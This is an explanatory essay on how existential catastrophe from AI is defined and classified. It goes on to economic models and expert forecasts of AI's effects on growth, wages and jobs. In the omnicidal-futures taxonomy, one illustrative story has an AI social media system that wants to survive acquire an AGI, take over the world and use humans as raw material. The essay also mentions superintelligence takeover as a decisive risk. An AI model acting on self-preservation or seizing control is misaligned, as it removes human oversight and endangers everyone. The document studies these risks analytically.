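Extinction is the natural zero point, because an empty world contains nothing good or bad. A future full of lasting suffering would plausibly be worse. Bostrom's four kinds of existential risk don't separate futures that are better than extinction from those that are worse. A flawed realisation, for example, could be a pleasant civilisation that wastes most of its potential, or one where most beings live in agony. The grid in his 2013 paper did leave room for a severity beyond "crushing", which he labelled "hellish".

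How far the scale extends below zero can matter more than everything else. In the same illustration with three moral theories, two of them value the worst feasible future at −1. The third limits how good the future can be but not how bad, and values the worst one at −10,000. On that theory, a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst future cancels out a near-certainty of the best. MacAskill and Assadi think that badness almost certainly has no limit, because one can always add more awful things to a world. They acknowledge that if goodness does have a limit, preventing extinction could make the future worse in expectation.

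Some people doubt that extinction is very bad. Greaves mentions those who give reducing suffering much more weight than increasing happiness, and those who think humans do more harm to other animals than good to themselves. She defines an existential catastrophe as anything at least about as bad as premature extinction, but accepts that these people would need a different benchmark. They might still regard a permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe.

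The "extremely bad" category in the AI Impacts surveys covers both extinction and lasting suffering, so the answers don't show whether a researcher would accept a permanent dictatorship to prevent extinction.

### Is a comfortable future without human control a catastrophe?

Under the benevolent dictator, people are safe and content but can't change who rules them. Aaronson would accept such a world and Barak would not. It is a catastrophe by Bostrom's definition if it permanently and drastically limits what humanity can become, however happy people are. Its classification by Greaves's benchmark depends mostly on how many beings will live under the dictator and how well. A dictator that spread flourishing life across the galaxy could easily meet the benchmark, while one that kept a small population on Earth might not.

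Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, whether the takeover is a catastrophe depends on how good the future was expected to be beforehand. Suppose the takeover leads to a future worth 30 out of 100. Someone who had expected a future worth 90 should call it a catastrophe, because two-thirds of the expected value has been lost. Someone who had thought extinction almost certain, and so expected only 5, should call it a eucatastrophe, because the expected value has increased sixfold. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind, so at most one of these people is right, but nobody can look up the objective probability that AI would otherwise have killed everyone.

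Even people who don't value freedom for its own sake have a practical reason to worry about losing control. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that a pleasant world can have serious flaws that nobody notices, people need to be able to change course when they discover one. They couldn't do that under a dictator, so any mistakes would be permanent, even if the dictator was right about almost everything.

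### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive AI risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, typically a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken society until an otherwise manageable shock brings it down. Bostrom's 2002 scheme included a similar distinction between bangs, which are relatively sudden, and whimpers, which are gradual and irrevocable but happen only to posthuman civilisations.

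Small losses that add up slowly can do as much damage as one decisive event, so they should count as a catastrophe too. Definitions that refer to "an event" can miss them. Suppose the future loses 3 percent of its expected value every year. After 50 years, 78 percent is gone, though only a small fraction was lost in any one year. One can treat all 50 years as one event, but someone living in year ten would have little reason to do so unless she expected the decline to continue.

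Gradual change also makes it harder to distinguish Bostrom's endurable risks from his terminal ones. MacAskill and Assadi describe a dictator who secures power for only ten years, uses that time to find a way to stay in power for another 20, and during that second period gets AGI that can keep him in power indefinitely. The first ten years would look endurable, like Bostrom's ten-year empire.

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, focus on whether a change lasts, regardless of how fast it happens. Besides global catastrophe and extinction, their list of impacts includes "lock-in", where important features of the world stay fixed for an extremely long time, and "trajectory change", which makes every later period better or worse. Ending all disease would be a trajectory change for the better. AI can make each of these impacts more or less likely,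 so the list covers both good and bad effects.

### Sorting by who meant to kill

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, consider only futures in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans. These are about equally severe, so Critch and Tsimerman sort them by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. They illustrate each class with a story:

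- **Nobody.** Robots gain legal rights and come to outnumber people as consumers and voters. Solar panels replace farms because farming is less profitable, and most people starve.
- **States.** Countries program their red lines into fleets of drones, which answer each violation with a larger one until the war has killed almost everyone.
- **Institutions.** Robotics companies end up at war with governments. One releases a deadly pathogen, hoping to use its private vaccine as a bargaining chip, and the bargaining fails.
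- **Individuals.** Terrorists rehearse an attack in a simulated world until they have worked out every problem, then carry it out in reality.
- **AI.** A social media system that wants to survive acquires a copy of an AGI, and the two take over the world with human allies. Their regime later uses the remaining humans as raw material.

All five stories score the same on a scale of severity, but they call for different precautions. A treaty against automatic retaliation might prevent the drone war but would not keep farms open. Controls on dangerous pathogens might stop the robotics company but not the social media system. Survival requires avoiding all five. If each had an independent 2 percent chance, the total risk would be 9.6 percent, and eliminating one would only reduce it to 7.8 percent.

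Critch and Tsimerman recommend no precautions. Any power that could prevent such a disaster has to belong to somebody, and they leave the question of who should have it to politics.

Intent is also an incomplete guide to responsibility. Nobody in the farming story wants humanity to die, but landowners contribute by replacing their crops, and legislators contribute by letting them. Some disasters also have more than one responsible party. Critch and Tsimerman assign a future to the first class that fits, in the order above, and they count an intent to kill some people if it ends up killing nearly everyone. In the social media story, a large part of humanity dies in a war between human factions before the AIs kill the rest. If the war had killed almost everyone, the same events would have belonged to an earlier class, even though the AI started it.

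Critch and Tsimerman also leave out extinction through falling birth rates, because nobody is killed. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, that future would be worth 0, the same as the drone war if it left no survivors.

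## What economic models say about growth and wages

Economists disagree about how much AI will raise productivity. Haskel and Corrado cite estimates for the next decade that range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year, and some growth models allow for far more. Most of the disagreement comes from assumptions about what AI will be able to do, such as how many tasks it can take over and whether it can do research. Whether wages rise or fall depends on similar assumptions, and it largely determines whether the change is good for wage earners.

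### Acemoglu's small estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won a Nobel prize in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, treats AI as a way to do existing tasks more cheaply. His formula is:

gain in TFP over ten years = share of tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. AI's effect on TFP can be estimated in the same way as its effect on a single firm's costs. If accounting makes up 10 percent of a firm's costs and AI makes accounting 20 percent cheaper, the firm's total costs fall by 2 percent.

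Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, break the estimate into four numbers:

- AI could save a lot of time on tasks that make up 19.9 percent of GDP.
- Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those tasks.
- AI would cut the labour cost of those tasks by 27 percent.
- Labour makes up 57 percent of their total cost.

The share of tasks affected is 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent. The average cost saving is 0.27 × 0.57, or 15.4 percent. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years, which is 0.07 percentage points a year.

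Acemoglu has since revised this figure slightly downwards, from 0.71 percent in his first draft, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), to 0.66 percent. The later figure implies a cost saving of about 14 percent instead of 15. He also thinks that early studies exaggerate the gains because they cover tasks that AI learns easily, while harder tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success. Allowing for the harder tasks lowered the draft's estimate to less than 0.55 percent, and the later one to less than 0.53 percent, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, June 2026) still gave his estimate as roughly 0.55 percent, so it has hardly changed in two years, although AI systems have improved considerably.

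Better AI would raise some of the four numbers. Acemoglu acknowledged in Fortune (2024) that models might soon do much more than his 4.6 percent of tasks. But even if AI affected every task in the economy and cut costs by the same 15.4 percent on each, TFP would rise by only 15.4 percent over ten years, or about 1.4 percent a year. The formula can't produce explosive growth unless AI makes a large part of all work almost free. It also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which Acemoglu says could make his estimate too low.

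AI's economic effect could be small and still be bad. Acemoglu expects AI to widen the gap between income from capital and income from labour. He also notes that some of the new tasks AI creates may harm society, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online, even though this work adds to GDP.

### Middling estimates from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula. They assume that AI could help with 60 percent of tasks, based on a study of the abilities each job requires. They also assume that firms will find AI profitable for 50 percent of those tasks, because computing gets about 22 percent cheaper every year. They raise the labour saving to 40 percent by including a study in which programmers with an AI assistant became 56 percent more productive. Acemoglu had left that study out because the programming task was too narrow. The result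 is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, or 6.8 percent over ten years, which is 0.68 percentage points a year and nearly ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

Their estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. They call 0.68 the median, but it comes from choosing one plausible value for each input, so it doesn't mean that the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower.

Aghion and Bunel also compare AI with earlier technologies. Productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 to 3.1 percent a year when factories adopted electricity, and growth in the United States rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent during the computer boom. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. The method's most important assumption is that AI is comparable to these technologies, which people who expect little from AI doubt. Aghion and Bunel repeated the range in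 a later opinion article in Arab News, *Ignore the doomsayers*.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, added the speed of adoption to the calculation. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) assumes that AI raises productivity by an average of 30 percent on the tasks it can help with. In the slow scenario, firms adopt AI at the pace they adopted electricity. The medium scenario uses the pace of computers and the internet, and the fast one uses that of mobile phones. By 2034, between 30 and about 60 percent of American firms would use AI in their core business, depending on the scenario.

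The OECD estimates that AI would then add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and between 0.2 and 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, which have fewer jobs in finance, software and professional services. Computers and the internet added about 1 to 1.5 points a year in the United States in the mid-1990s. Labour productivity is output per unit of labour, and it usually grows faster than total factor productivity (TFP) because firms also buy more equipment for each worker. It is therefore misleading to compare the OECD's 1.3 directly with Acemoglu's 0.07, which is an estimate of TFP growth.

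The OECD economists have raised their TFP estimates over time. *Miracle or Myth?* (2024) gave 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) gave 0.3 to 0.7 for the United States. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) modelled 65 American industries separately and estimated up to 0.9.

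Data on how people use AI haven't settled the matter either. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic used records of work done with Claude, and the same task-based framework as Acemoglu, to estimate a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. Anthropic has the best data on what its customers do, but it benefits from a high estimate, and people who already use Claude probably do work that suits it better than most work does.

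These estimates differ less from each other than they do from explosive growth. An economy that produces 100 and grows 2 percent a year without AI would produce 122 after ten years. It would produce 123 under Acemoglu's estimate, 130 if AI added Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points to annual growth, and 138 if AI added 1.3 points. At 30 percent growth a year, it would produce 1,379.

### Why growth could accelerate

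Growth that fast requires AI to do more than make existing tasks cheaper. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines take over production, research or both.

At present, production needs both machines and workers. If a factory doubles its machines but keeps the same number of workers, its output falls well short of doubling. Economies can build more machines but can't easily add workers, so long-run growth has depended on technology that makes workers about 2 percent more productive each year.

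If machines could do all the work of production, they could also build more machines. Suppose every 100 machines build 20 new ones a year. The number of machines and total output then grow 20 percent a year, even without new inventions. If technology also improves, so that 100 machines build 21 the next year and 22 the year after, the growth rate rises.

Automating research alone has a less certain effect, because new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. One estimate in Trammell and Korinek's review implies that each doubling of technology takes about eight times as much research effort as the one before. If machines did the research but people were still essential to production, each doubling would only double the resources available for research, so progress would slow down unless the population grew.

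Ideas are easier to find in some fields, such as computer chips and AI software, where the estimates suggest that a doubling takes less than twice as much research. Each improvement would then add more than enough research capacity to produce the next one, and progress could accelerate even if people still did part of the work elsewhere in the economy. Trammell and Korinek also estimate that, if AI software became as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The supply of chips has been doubling about every ten months.

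Automating both production and research makes acceleration much more likely, because the machines keep building more machines. Suppose again that each doubling of technology takes eight times as much research as the last, and that machines do the research as well as build more machines. If the number of machines grows 20 percent a year, it rises eightfold in about 11 years. Technology then doubles, so machines build new machines twice as fast. At 40 percent growth, the next eightfold increase takes about six years, and at 80 percent the one after that takes about three and a half. Each doubling of technology therefore comes sooner than the last, even though it takes eight times as much research.

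Mathematically, this process reaches infinite output at a finite date, which can't happen in reality. Land, energy and minerals could limit growth, but owners of natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income today. In one of the models, with a constant population and technology improving 1 percent a year, full automation of production raises growth from 1.5 to 20 percent a year even though resources stay fixed. If resources later became hard to do without, growth would eventually slow. Research might also be hard to speed up because some experiments have to be done in sequence. Companies might also invest less in inventions if they expected a better one to replace each within weeks.

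Trammell and Korinek don't say how likely any of this is. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) judged explosive growth plausible if AI could substitute broadly for human labour, but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted. They were unsure how strictly governments would regulate AI, how quickly automation would spread, and whether production would run into physical limits. Their forecast is conditional, so a reader who doubts that AI will be able to do most human work has reason to think explosive growth less likely than Erdil and Besiroglu do.

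Trammell and Korinek found no sign of acceleration in the economic data up to 2025. This is evidence that an acceleration had not already begun, but weaker evidence about the future, because a boom that started inside AI research would produce few early signs in the national accounts. Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* describes a study in which researchers estimated that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion of output in 2025, and that this output was growing about 2,600 percent a year after adjustment for quality. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic. Because the sector makes up less than 1 percent of the economy, it could improve very quickly without much effect on total growth.

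### The bottleneck objection

Many economists doubt that growth would accelerate in this way, because almost everything people buy takes many kinds of work. Suppose that building a house takes 1,000 hours of work and that machines learn to do 900 of them at almost no cost. If the builders all move to the other 100 hours, they can build ten times as many houses, but further improvements to the automated work can't help them build more. In that case, AI raises output to a much higher level, and then growth slows again.

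The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use the term "weak links" for tasks that have not been automated. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* reports their finding that automation leads to explosive growth only if it removes every weak link. The paper also argues that the last weak link will be checking the machines' work, and that growth would stay limited even if AI did 99 percent of everything else.

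Even with this kind of bottleneck, output in the house example could rise a hundredfold if people were needed for only 1 percent of the work. By comparison, American income per person has risen about eighteenfold since 1870. If the hundredfold rise took 20 years, growth would average 26 percent a year. The bottleneck argument is therefore much better evidence against endless acceleration than against a very large impact.

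The limit also rises whenever machines can do more of the remaining tasks. Once machines can do 950 of the 1,000 hours, people can build twice as many houses as when machines did 900. Trammell and Korinek show that output keeps growing exponentially if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions a newer model in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

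Trammell and Korinek give two reasons why every task might eventually be automated. People have a limited set of abilities, so machines that matched all of them could do any new job that people could do. Human labor would also become more expensive as the economy grew, so even very costly machines would eventually be worth building. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers the hardest case, physical work, and takes its name from the observation that machines struggle with movements people find easy. If automating an essential physical task takes a huge amount of computing power, the task remains a bottleneck as long as computing power is limited. If computing power can grow without limit, the task remains a bottleneck only if no amount of computing power could automate it.

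*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data and computing power as inputs that could hold back AI systems that improve their successors. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models progress in capability, which lets AI do more of the research, and in efficiency, which lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if doubling total research effort at least doubles both. Human researchers limit progress if capability lags, and there are too few AI researchers if efficiency does. Rising test scores alone therefore don't show that research is about to speed up sharply.

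### When wages fall

In the same models, output can grow very fast while wages collapse. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs for each task. In their model, machines gradually become able to do more complex tasks. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines will eventually do all of them, but if there is no limit, some work always remains for people.

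Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, summarises the four main scenarios:

- **Slow automation.** People keep moving to harder tasks, and output grows about 2 percent a year.
- **Baseline AGI.** Machines learn to do everything over 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first but collapse before automation is complete.
- **Aggressive AGI.** The same thing happens much faster, and the economy soon reaches very high growth.
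- **A burst of automation.** Machines take over many tasks quickly, which lowers wages, but difficult tasks remain. Wages eventually start growing again.

Once machines can do everything, a worker earns only as much as it costs to hire machines that do the same job.

A simple calculation shows why wages can rise first and fall later. Suppose an economy has 20 workers, and each worker or machine produces one unit of any task it can do. The economy needs every kind of task and can't easily replace one with another. (The table uses the task model in Trammell and Korinek's review, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5.)

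| Share of tasks machines can do | Machines | Total output | Wage per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 51 | 2.3 |
| 60% | 100 | 86 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 100 | 119 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 100 | 120 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 379 | 14.3 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1.0 |

With 100 machines, automation at first raises wages, because workers can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do, which are in high demand. After that, workers crowd into too few tasks, and each extra hour of their work is worth less. More machines help workers a great deal as long as some tasks still need people. With 1,000 machines and 80 percent of tasks automated, each worker earns 14.3. When machines can also do the remaining 20 percent, output nearly triples but wages fall by 93 percent.

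Wages therefore rise or fall depending on whether people keep some essential tasks to themselves and whether the economy builds machines fast enough to keep up with automation. The tasks that hold back growth also keep wages high, so if AI removed every bottleneck, as some people hope, it would also remove this support for wages.

The collapse is less certain than it looks in the table, because the final wage of 1.0 assumes that a worker does only as much as one machine. If a worker could do as much as 20 machines, the wage under full automation would be 20. Trammell and Korinek make this point about Korinek and Suh's results, because past data can't show how productive people will be compared with machines that don't exist yet. They also find that wages keep rising if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, as they might be if customers still wanted human childminders, athletes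 or priests. Wages do worse if land and other natural resources are scarce, or if owners move capital from workers' equipment into robots.

Falling wages also don't have to make workers poor. In the table's last row, the machines earn 1,000 and the workers 20 in total. If the government taxed a third of the machines' income and shared it equally among the workers, each would have about 17.7, more than the 14.3 they earned before full automation. These models don't cover the political question of whether a government would do that when the owners have so much more money than everyone else.

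### The Dallas Fed's chart

The most widely shared picture of these possibilities came from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the regional banks of the US central bank. Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, published in June 2025, charted American GDP per person since 1870 and drew four paths to 2050:

- The historical trend continues, at about 1.9 percent a year.
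- AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years.
- In a benign "singularity", AI surpasses human intelligence and ends scarcity, so income shoots upwards.
- In a malign one, machines wipe out humanity and income falls to zero.

Wynne and Derr called the two singularity paths hypothetical and wrote that there was little evidence for putting much weight on them. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, objected that no model or data lay behind them. That is a fair description, but giving the two lines false precision would make the chart more misleading.

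An extra 0.3 points of annual growth would make income about 3 percent higher after ten years than it would otherwise be. That is $3,000 on an income of $100,000, which fits Wynne and Derr's remark that the gain would be a few thousand dollars. But 0.3 is the bottom of a range from Goldman Sachs economists, whose median of 1.5 points would make income about 16 percent higher. Wynne and Derr call the 0.3 scenario "more reasonable" without explaining why they chose the lowest figure.

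The chart shows how far apart the possibilities are, and that the best and worst paths both begin with machines more intelligent than people. Wynne and Derr take only the modest paths seriously, but the chart gives no probabilities, so a reader could easily mistake its four lines for comparable forecasts.

Income per person is also a poor measure of extinction. If nobody is alive, GDP per person is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Growth might also look normal in the years before the disaster. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's expectation that growth will stay at 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly dies. In that scenario, no downturn would give advance warning.

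The benign path shows only an average, which can rise while workers' pay falls. In the table above, the wage drops from 14.3 to 1.0 as machines take over the last tasks, but that economy would still look like a benign singularity on this chart.

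## What experts forecast for growth and jobs under each scenario

Economic models estimate how AI would affect growth and wages under various assumptions, but they don't show which assumptions experts believe. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Between October 2025 and February 2026, participants forecast the state of the US economy in 2030 and 2050, and made separate forecasts assuming slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

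The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the 4,866 invited experts finished it. Of the 69 economists, 24 work on AI, 43 work on growth and technology, and only two came from a list of famous economists such as Nobel prize winners. Participants were younger and more often European than the invited group as a whole, so Karger and colleagues gave extra weight to the under-represented groups, which barely changed the results. As in the LEAP question about the Technological Richter Scale, participants could win prizes for the best explanations but not for accuracy.

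### Three scenarios about what AI can do

The scenarios describe AI in 2030 across research, problem-solving, creative work, independent action and robotics:

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
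- **Moderate.** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance programming jobs that would take a person five days, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells. Robots wash dishes as fast as people do, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals, customer service agents and clerical workers, and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer prize. Robots can help in any home or factory.

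AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios don't specify how much people use AI, and Karger and colleagues reminded participants that laws, social norms and practical difficulties could delay its use. A hospital could have no robots in the rapid scenario, as long as robots that could do the work existed.

Real progress may not match any of the three descriptions. If the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling about every four months, as METR found, and the trend carried over to freelance work, AI would get from one-day to five-day programming jobs in a little over nine months. Programming could then reach the moderate level while robots were still at the slow one. Participants therefore estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best overall match. Their average answers were:

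| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Forecasts differ much less between groups than between individuals within a group. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress a 17 percent chance or less, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more.

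LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main study. Some of the difference may come from who was surveyed. The LEAP answers also came later than many of those in the main study, so experts may have begun to expect faster progress.

### What economists expect in each scenario

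The economists' median forecasts were:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Annual growth, 2045–49 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth, 2050 | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |

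The last column shows the forecast without any assumption about AI. For comparison, growth averaged about 2.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2025. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent in January 2025. The richest tenth of households held 71.2 percent of wealth in 2023.

The economists' overall growth forecast is about equal to the average of their forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by the probability they give each one. For 2025–29, that average is 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3, or 2.5 percent. Doubt that AI will progress rapidly is only part of the reason economists expect near-normal growth, because they would expect only 3.3 percent even if they were certain of rapid progress. Doubling the chance of rapid progress to 28 percent, at the expense of slow progress, would raise the overall forecast by only 0.2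 points. This helps explain why LEAP's economists, who thought rapid progress more likely, also forecast 2.5 percent.

Economists are much less sure about the rapid scenario than the median forecasts suggest. The typical economist sees an 80 percent chance that growth in 2045–49 will be between 1 and 7 percent a year. Growth of 1 percent would be slower than today's, while growth of 7 percent would double the economy about every ten years. The equivalent ranges are 45.5 to 61 percent for labor force participation in 2050 and 69.9 to 85.2 percent for the richest tenth's share of wealth.

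The other groups expected somewhat faster growth in the rapid scenario by 2045–49, with medians of 5.3 percent a year among AI experts, 4.5 percent among the public and 4.0 percent among superforecasters. All are far below the 30 percent that writers on AI call explosive.

### Where the 10 million lost jobs come from

Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would mean roughly 10 million fewer American jobs by 2050. Economists expect the labor force participation rate, which was 62 percent in February 2026, to fall 7 points by 2050 in the rapid scenario. They also expect it to fall 2.8 points in the slow scenario, because of ageing and other trends that have little to do with AI. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. That is 60 percent of the whole fall, though they describe it as "roughly half". 4.2 percent of the 270 million Americans aged 16 and over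 is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million.

This estimate of lost jobs counts only people who leave the labour force, not those looking for work. Economists expect unemployment of 6 percent in 2050 if progress is rapid and 5 percent if it is slow. Including this difference raises the number of lost jobs to about 12 million. Economists also expect 6 percent unemployment in 2030 in the rapid scenario, well below the 10 to 20 percent that Amodei suggested in 2025 was possible within five years.

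Lower participation isn't necessarily bad. Some people retire early because their shares have done well, while others give up looking for work after years of rejected applications. Economists don't seem to expect general hardship. They forecast that median household income, after inflation, will rise from about $81,000 in 2023 to about $92,000 in 2050 with slow progress and $100,000 with rapid progress.

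Economists also expect workers' share of output to fall from 55 percent to 45 percent by 2050 in the rapid scenario, compared with 50 percent in their overall forecast. Even so, their forecasts don't imply the collapse in wages that occurs in some of Korinek's scenarios. Karger and colleagues estimate that the economy in 2050 would be worth $54.7 trillion with rapid progress and $43.7 trillion in the overall forecast. Workers would then earn about $24.6 trillion and $21.9 trillion respectively. Rapid progress would also leave fewer people in the labour force, so pay per participant would be about 19 percent higher. This estimate is rough, partly because the question about workers' share covers only businesses outside farming.

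Rapid AI progress might not make people happier. On a scale from 0 to 10, economists expect Americans' average life satisfaction in 2050 to be 6.5 with rapid progress and 6.7, the same as today, with slow progress. The median forecasts for rapid progress therefore describe a richer country with more concentrated wealth, fewer workers and slightly less satisfied people. Whether that is better than the slow scenario depends on the standard used to judge it.

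### Why expect strong AI and near-normal growth?

Economists' most common explanation was that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Economists also mentioned shortages of chips, energy and data centres, an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars. Some thought that rapid AI progress could itself hold back growth by causing unrest or driving many people out of work.

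Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth before 2030, but a weaker one for 2050, when firms would have had 20 years to adopt the AI of the rapid scenario. In that scenario, economists forecast that generative AI will assist 24 percent of work hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050, but that growth will rise only from 3.3 to 3.5 percent.

One possible explanation is that the benefits come between 2030 and 2044. The survey asked about growth in 2025–29 and 2045–49 but not in the years between, so a boom that had ended by 2045 would not appear in the answers. However, a median household income of $100,000 in 2050 implies growth of only about 0.8 percent a year since 2023, so few economists probably expected a large boom, unless they thought nearly all the gains would go to the rich.

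Another possible explanation is that the forecasts are too close to historical experience. Karger and colleagues raise this possibility because the survey prominently displayed past data where participants entered their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that some economists doubted double-digit growth because no developed country had sustained it. But no country has had machines that surpass people at most tasks either, so the lack of a precedent is weak evidence about the rapid scenario.

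The forecasts for particular kinds of work also suggest that some economists didn't take the rapid scenario literally. In that scenario, AI outperforms all paralegals and clerical workers, but economists expect 20 to 21 percent of the labour force to work in business and analytical jobs in both 2030 and 2050, about the same as today. They expect skilled trades and industrial work to shrink to 8 percent by 2050, and care and service work to grow to 57 percent even though robots could help in any home. Laws and customers' preferences could keep people in these jobs. But AI experts expect the business and analytical share to fall to 18 percent by 2050, and superforecasters expect it to fall to 16 percent.

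History is some evidence against explosive growth, since even electricity didn't visibly raise America's long-run growth rate. The forecasters who predicted the fastest growth thought that scientific breakthroughs would outweigh any obstacles. Some also doubted that GDP would still be a useful measure, for instance because it is unclear whether production in space would count.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

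Most published forecasts of AI's economic impact assume that AI stops improving. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, criticizes the estimates by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel for this. In another post, which Karger and colleagues quote, he concludes that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress and much less about the economics. If he is right, Acemoglu and the people who expect explosive growth might largely agree once they assumed the same AI progress.

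Karger and colleagues designed their survey to separate disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its economic effects. They illustrate the method with two invented forecasters, called Ana and Ben here. Ana gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects economic growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it doesn't. Ben gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent growth if it happens and 2.4 percent if it doesn't. Weighting each case by its probability, Ana expects 4.4 percent growth and Ben about 2.8 percent. If Ana also gave rapid progress a 10 percent chance, her forecast would fall to 2.6 percent, so nearly all of their disagreement is about how likely rapid progress is.

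The calculation for the real participants has four steps:

1. Participants give the probability of each scenario. They also give a low, middle and high forecast for each outcome, both overall and assuming rapid progress.
2. The researchers fit a probability curve to each person's forecasts. They then work out what that person must expect without rapid progress for the answers to be consistent. They drop people whose answers can't be made consistent, which removed about 16 percent of economists' growth forecasts for 2050.
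3. They pool everyone's curves and measure the total variance, which is a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread.
4. They divide the variance into uncertainty within each person's own forecast and disagreement between people, and divide each of those into a part about AI progress and a part about its effects.

The results for economists were:

| Source of variance | Growth, 2025–29 | Participation, 2050 |
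|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about outcomes within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about whether progress will be rapid | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about whether progress will be rapid | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For near-term growth, disagreement about effects is therefore more than 50 times as important as disagreement about rapid progress. For labor force participation in 2050, it is about 200 times as important. Each economist's own uncertainty is larger than either kind of disagreement, and most of the variance would remain even if all the economists agreed.

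The result also depends on how much people think rapid progress would affect growth. Suppose economists typically differ by 10 percentage points on the chance of rapid progress, and they think it would add 1 point to growth. Their overall forecasts would then differ by only 0.1 points. If they thought it would add 20 points, their forecasts would differ by 2 points. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who agree that rapid progress would cause explosive growth, even if he is wrong about the economists in this survey.

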